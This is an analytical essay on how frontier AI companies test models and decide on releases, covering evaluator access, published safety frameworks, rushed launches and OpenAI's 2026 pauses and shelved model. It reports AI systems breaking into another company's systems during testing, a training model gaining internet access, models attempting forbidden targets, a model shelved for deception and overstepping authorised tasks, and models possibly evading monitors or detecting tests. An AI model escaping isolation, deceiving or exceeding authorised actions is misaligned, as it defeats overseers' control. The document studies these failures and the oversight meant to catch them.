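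Many outlets repeated the story, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the later articles about test times all rely on the same eight people. Windows Central treated the story as apparent support for Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who said when he left in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike's criticism is separate evidence about the company's priorities.

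By July 2026, outside evaluators were describing similar problems at more than one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes some who had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

Suppose the cap allows 2,000 test runs a day and four groups share it equally. Each group can complete 2,500 runs in five days. If none fails, the group can use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below about 1 in 800. Four weeks would allow 14,000 runs and, again with no failures, a claim of below about 1 in 4,700.

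Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because they depend on companies' goodwill. Companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This could also affect what evaluators publish, since they might lose access to the next model after a harsh report, although Chan did not describe a case of this happening.

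Testing has become more expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Canal sells evaluations and so benefits from larger budgets, but a developer that refuses to pay will probably get an easier test.

A longer testing window before release would not prevent every harm. OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, before any public release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

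### What staff have said publicly

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring some releases forward in response to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). This is unusually direct evidence that a rival affected release dates, because Altman had the authority to change them and was speaking on the record. His statement does not show that OpenAI dropped any tests, as the products may have been nearly ready. Around the same time, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble, though he was warning about the industry's direction rather than describing a particular test.

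The largest staff statement also says little about testing. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, so the statement was not a protest against management. It shows broad support for being able to slow down, but it doesn't show that the signatories thought their own companies tested too little.

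Concern has since turned to models that companies have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release these models. This complaint differs from the one in 2025. If the employees are right, more weeks of testing would mostly confirm that the companies should not release the models.

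### Who answers and who stays quiet

Companies with the least to report may be the least likely to answer a survey. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of nine AI companies completed a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, which grades their safety practices. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Studies that recruit individuals could be biased in either direction, because people who care about testing may be more willing to discuss it, and they may work for better-than-average teams or be unusually critical of ordinary ones.

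Current staff have reasons to say less than they know. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may profit if the company's value rises after a release, and may worry about legal trouble or breaking confidentiality agreements. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how some red-teamers do insecure contract work, and their contracts may also stop them from discussing their experiences.

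Former employees can speak more freely, but those who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stayed. Anonymous sources may still work at the company and have recent knowledge, but readers cannot check what they saw or whether they had a grievance. Eight people can establish that some tests lasted only days, especially when the company agrees that testing became shorter, but they cannot show whether most testers thought the time was too short. The same eight might come forward whether 10% or 90% of their colleagues agreed with them.

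An anonymous survey of everyone who tested a model would answer that question better, especially if an outside body ran it after every release. It could ask whether testers completed their planned tests, what they left out, and whether anyone overruled a finding. Comparing the answers across releases would show whether testers had to leave out more when a rival was about to launch.

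## What frontier AI companies publish and how they decide on releases

Frontier AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and some now also publish accounts of particular decisions. OpenAI has published the most material for comparing its rules with its decisions. In 2026 it delayed one model, paused training twice and shelved that model's successor.

The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies began as voluntary, but California law and the EU's code of practice now call for similar documents.

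### From threshold to incident response

Most of these policies start with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development of a Critical one.

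The framework covers only very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the flattering GPT-4o update fell outside it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. That framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

OpenAI next evaluates the model with automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that it may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Careless testing can miss abilities, which lowers the scores and makes the model look safer. OpenAI therefore treats the measured ability as a minimum, since someone with better tools may later get more out of the model.

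If a model crosses a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result it must achieve. They consider malicious users separately from a model that causes harm on its own. Refusals and restricted access help with the first risk, and limits on the model's permissions help with the second.

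The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard about as vague as the AI Act's "judged to be acceptable".

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releasing a model and can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a release. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the company does not promise to make the recommendation public. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often leadership has overruled the group, which would be one of the most direct measures of commercial pressure.

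After release, OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring and reports from staff, users and the press. It investigates the cause and decides whether the law requires a report. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires it to record foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold, known in safety cases as possible defeaters.

OpenAI added a disclosure rule in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company investigates every safeguard failure, even if nobody was harmed, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

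### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each capability threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. The company first used its third level of safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had.

About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the model against theft by employees who already had access to certain systems. Stopping such employees is very hard, so the narrower standard may have been sensible. But when a company changes a requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to trust its other requirements.

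Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. These reports can cover models that the company uses only internally, which an assessment tied to a public release would miss.

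Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, extended these reviews to some large internal deployments, because a model that can speed up AI research may also be dangerous inside the company. That version covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but its 2026 governance document lists manipulation as a category the company is still exploring.

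### What happens if a rival is less careful

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

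Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases one that blocks 50%. If OpenAI only had to stay ahead of the rival, it could drop to 55%. Its model would then answer 45% of dangerous requests, up from 5%. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

OpenAI could argue that anyone who was refused help by its model would use the rival's. This is reasonable if the two models are equally capable and easy to use. If OpenAI's is better, weaker safeguards would give attackers something new. The argument is also less convincing when several companies use it, because each may add only a little risk while together they add a lot.

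One argument for the clause is that a company has less to gain by cutting safeguards alone if it knows its rivals will respond. Askell and colleagues found that a smaller gain makes cooperation easier. But the clause also allows one careless company to lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its two main posts about holding back its Astra model in August 2026.

In a footnote from October 2024, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 went further and dropped the general promise to stop training whenever safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. It also said that many tests for dangerous capabilities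 had given ambiguous results, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards by itself.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader slows down when the danger is high enough. But several companies could each believe, or find it convenient to believe, that another company is ahead.

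OpenAI has since asked for common rules. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, though agreement with rivals may be hard to reach. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and gives people choice, but they also argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

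According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes that developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it, so companies could agree to it in principle and still disagree about whether a particular model has to wait.

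### Auditing the documents

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve policies and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve describe safeguards for release and some form of accountability. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven say that tests should try to bring out a model's full capabilities. This is a serious gap, because weak tests make a model look safer than it is.

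These counts show whether a policy contains a promise, but not how strict the promise is or whether the company keeps it. A policy that says the company will stop "if necessary" and one that names a test score can both count as having a condition. METR also helped invent these policies, so it is not a disinterested judge of whether they are useful.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers tried to grade companies' practice as well. They scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, mostly using public documents, research and news reports. According to Axios, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

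The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels, which they called "moving the goalposts". Seven months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. The two findings are compatible because a policy can still contain such conditions after they have been weakened, and because Anthropic rewrote its policy in the intervening months.

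The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. This objection is partly a disagreement about who should be responsible for safeguards, and it does not explain the low grades of companies that mostly keep their models on their own servers.

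About a month after the index marked OpenAI down for weakening its promise to pause, the company disclosed its first pause. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to rely on a policy's wording to predict what a company will do.

### Releases that critics called hasty

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The launch date appears to have limited the time for testing, though the report does not establish that the tests missed anything.

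Google was late in publishing its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025, and free users had access within a week. The model card, which summarises a model's tests and limitations, appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and critics said it lacked detail. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

Google said that it had tested the model before release and had planned to publish the model card at general availability because it considered the release experimental. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Members of the public used the model for three weeks before outsiders could check what Google had tested, and labeling the release "experimental" did not reduce their exposure. The delay is not evidence that Google skipped tests.

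OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it did not consider the model to be frontier. Its new *Preparedness Framework*, dated a day after the release, ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for variants of a model below the High threshold. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned versions and left this out of its list of changes. The distinction avoids the waste of testing every minor variant in full, but it also lets the developer decide which releases are minor, much as a provider under the AI Act describes the intended purpose of its own product.

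In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a published safety report and added one in August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release. They work for competitors, but anyone could verify that the report was missing.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

Some decisions in 2026 went in the other direction. The main dates come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from press reports.

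| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI halts some research work |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large run that it had held back |
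| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical but judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| By 11 September | GPT-6 Astra is on the market |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos Preview model for similar reasons in April, but that model was already finished. Governments can also slow a release. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026).

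OpenAI's conduct in August only partly matches its 2025 framework, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Some work on Astra continued under new security requirements, while many other tasks stayed paused.

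This satisfied the rule only if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was still writing and introducing them that month. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It had not yet done so on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. The company was therefore partly writing the rule while deciding how to apply it. That may be hard to avoid when models improve quickly, but it makes the original promise less useful as a constraint.

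OpenAI had substantial but mixed evidence for releasing Astra. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model, so the company had to rely on filters and monitoring for the rest. OpenAI also built tests based on the July break-in, in which the usual cyber safeguards did not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

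The second result looks excellent, but it comes from tests that OpenAI designed around a failure it already knew about. If OpenAI had run 100 of them, the rule of three would support only a claim that Astra fails this way in less than 3% of such situations. Astra could also behave better in the tests than in real use if it recognised that it was being tested.

In August, OpenAI said that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff missed the 30-minute target by roughly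 two hours.

OpenAI itself disclosed that delay, and it then halted far more than the one task. It has since introduced a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would not have helped much on 20 September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

The pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But a shortage of computing power may have made slowing down easier. Siddiqui notes that the shortage led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September, and a training pause could free chips for existing customers. The security incidents still explain the timing of the pauses better than the shortage does. In the earlier release formula, the incidents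 probably raised the company's estimate of the damage an undiscovered fault would do.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that tests can stop a release, because no public accident involving the model forced the decision. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

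The decision fits a change that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, when it said that behaviour problems could block a launch. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI had to accept a delay and discard a product, but it was not absent from the market for long. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The statement makes the company look good, but investors and customers also have reason to dislike it. If OpenAI published its planned and actual release dates, with the test results behind each delay, outsiders could measure the effect.

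Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from academics. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and said OpenAI would need to show that any improvement holds outside those tests.

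### Making the safety argument before training

On the day the press reported the shelving, OpenAI proposed a larger change to its process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not design.

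By November, OpenAI had divided the development and use of a model into three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Isolation is no longer practical once staff or customers use the model for real work, so the company then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on filters.

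These changes respond to the objection that a safety argument made only at release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made the same point as Hobbhahn about harm during training and internal use. It compared AI developers with laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved in the July break-in, so the concern is less speculative now than it could seem in 2025.

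The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that people who write a safety case for a finished system tend to look for evidence that it is safe. By then, fundamental changes are also expensive. An AI company faces the most pressure from customers, investors and rivals not to delay in the weeks before a launch. If it writes its safety case before training, it can still change what it builds.

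A safety case is harder to write before a training run because the developer can describe the environment in which the model will run but can only predict the model's abilities. It can base those predictions on results from smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August, and argue that the environment would limit the harm if the predictions proved wrong.

Suppose a model escapes its isolation in one training run in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in 20. Both layers would then fail in one run in 2,000, if monitoring works as well on models that escape as on other models. That is doubtful, because a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding what it is doing. If monitoring missed half of the escapes, both layers would fail in one run in 200. A developer would therefore have to test monitoring on its most capable models, and revise its safety case during training as the new model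 surpasses them.

Someone also has to be able to reject the argument. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that governments, not AI companies, should lead in setting enforceable limits. A regulator would not lose sales by stopping a training run, but it would need staff who could judge the evidence during the run and access to unreleased models.
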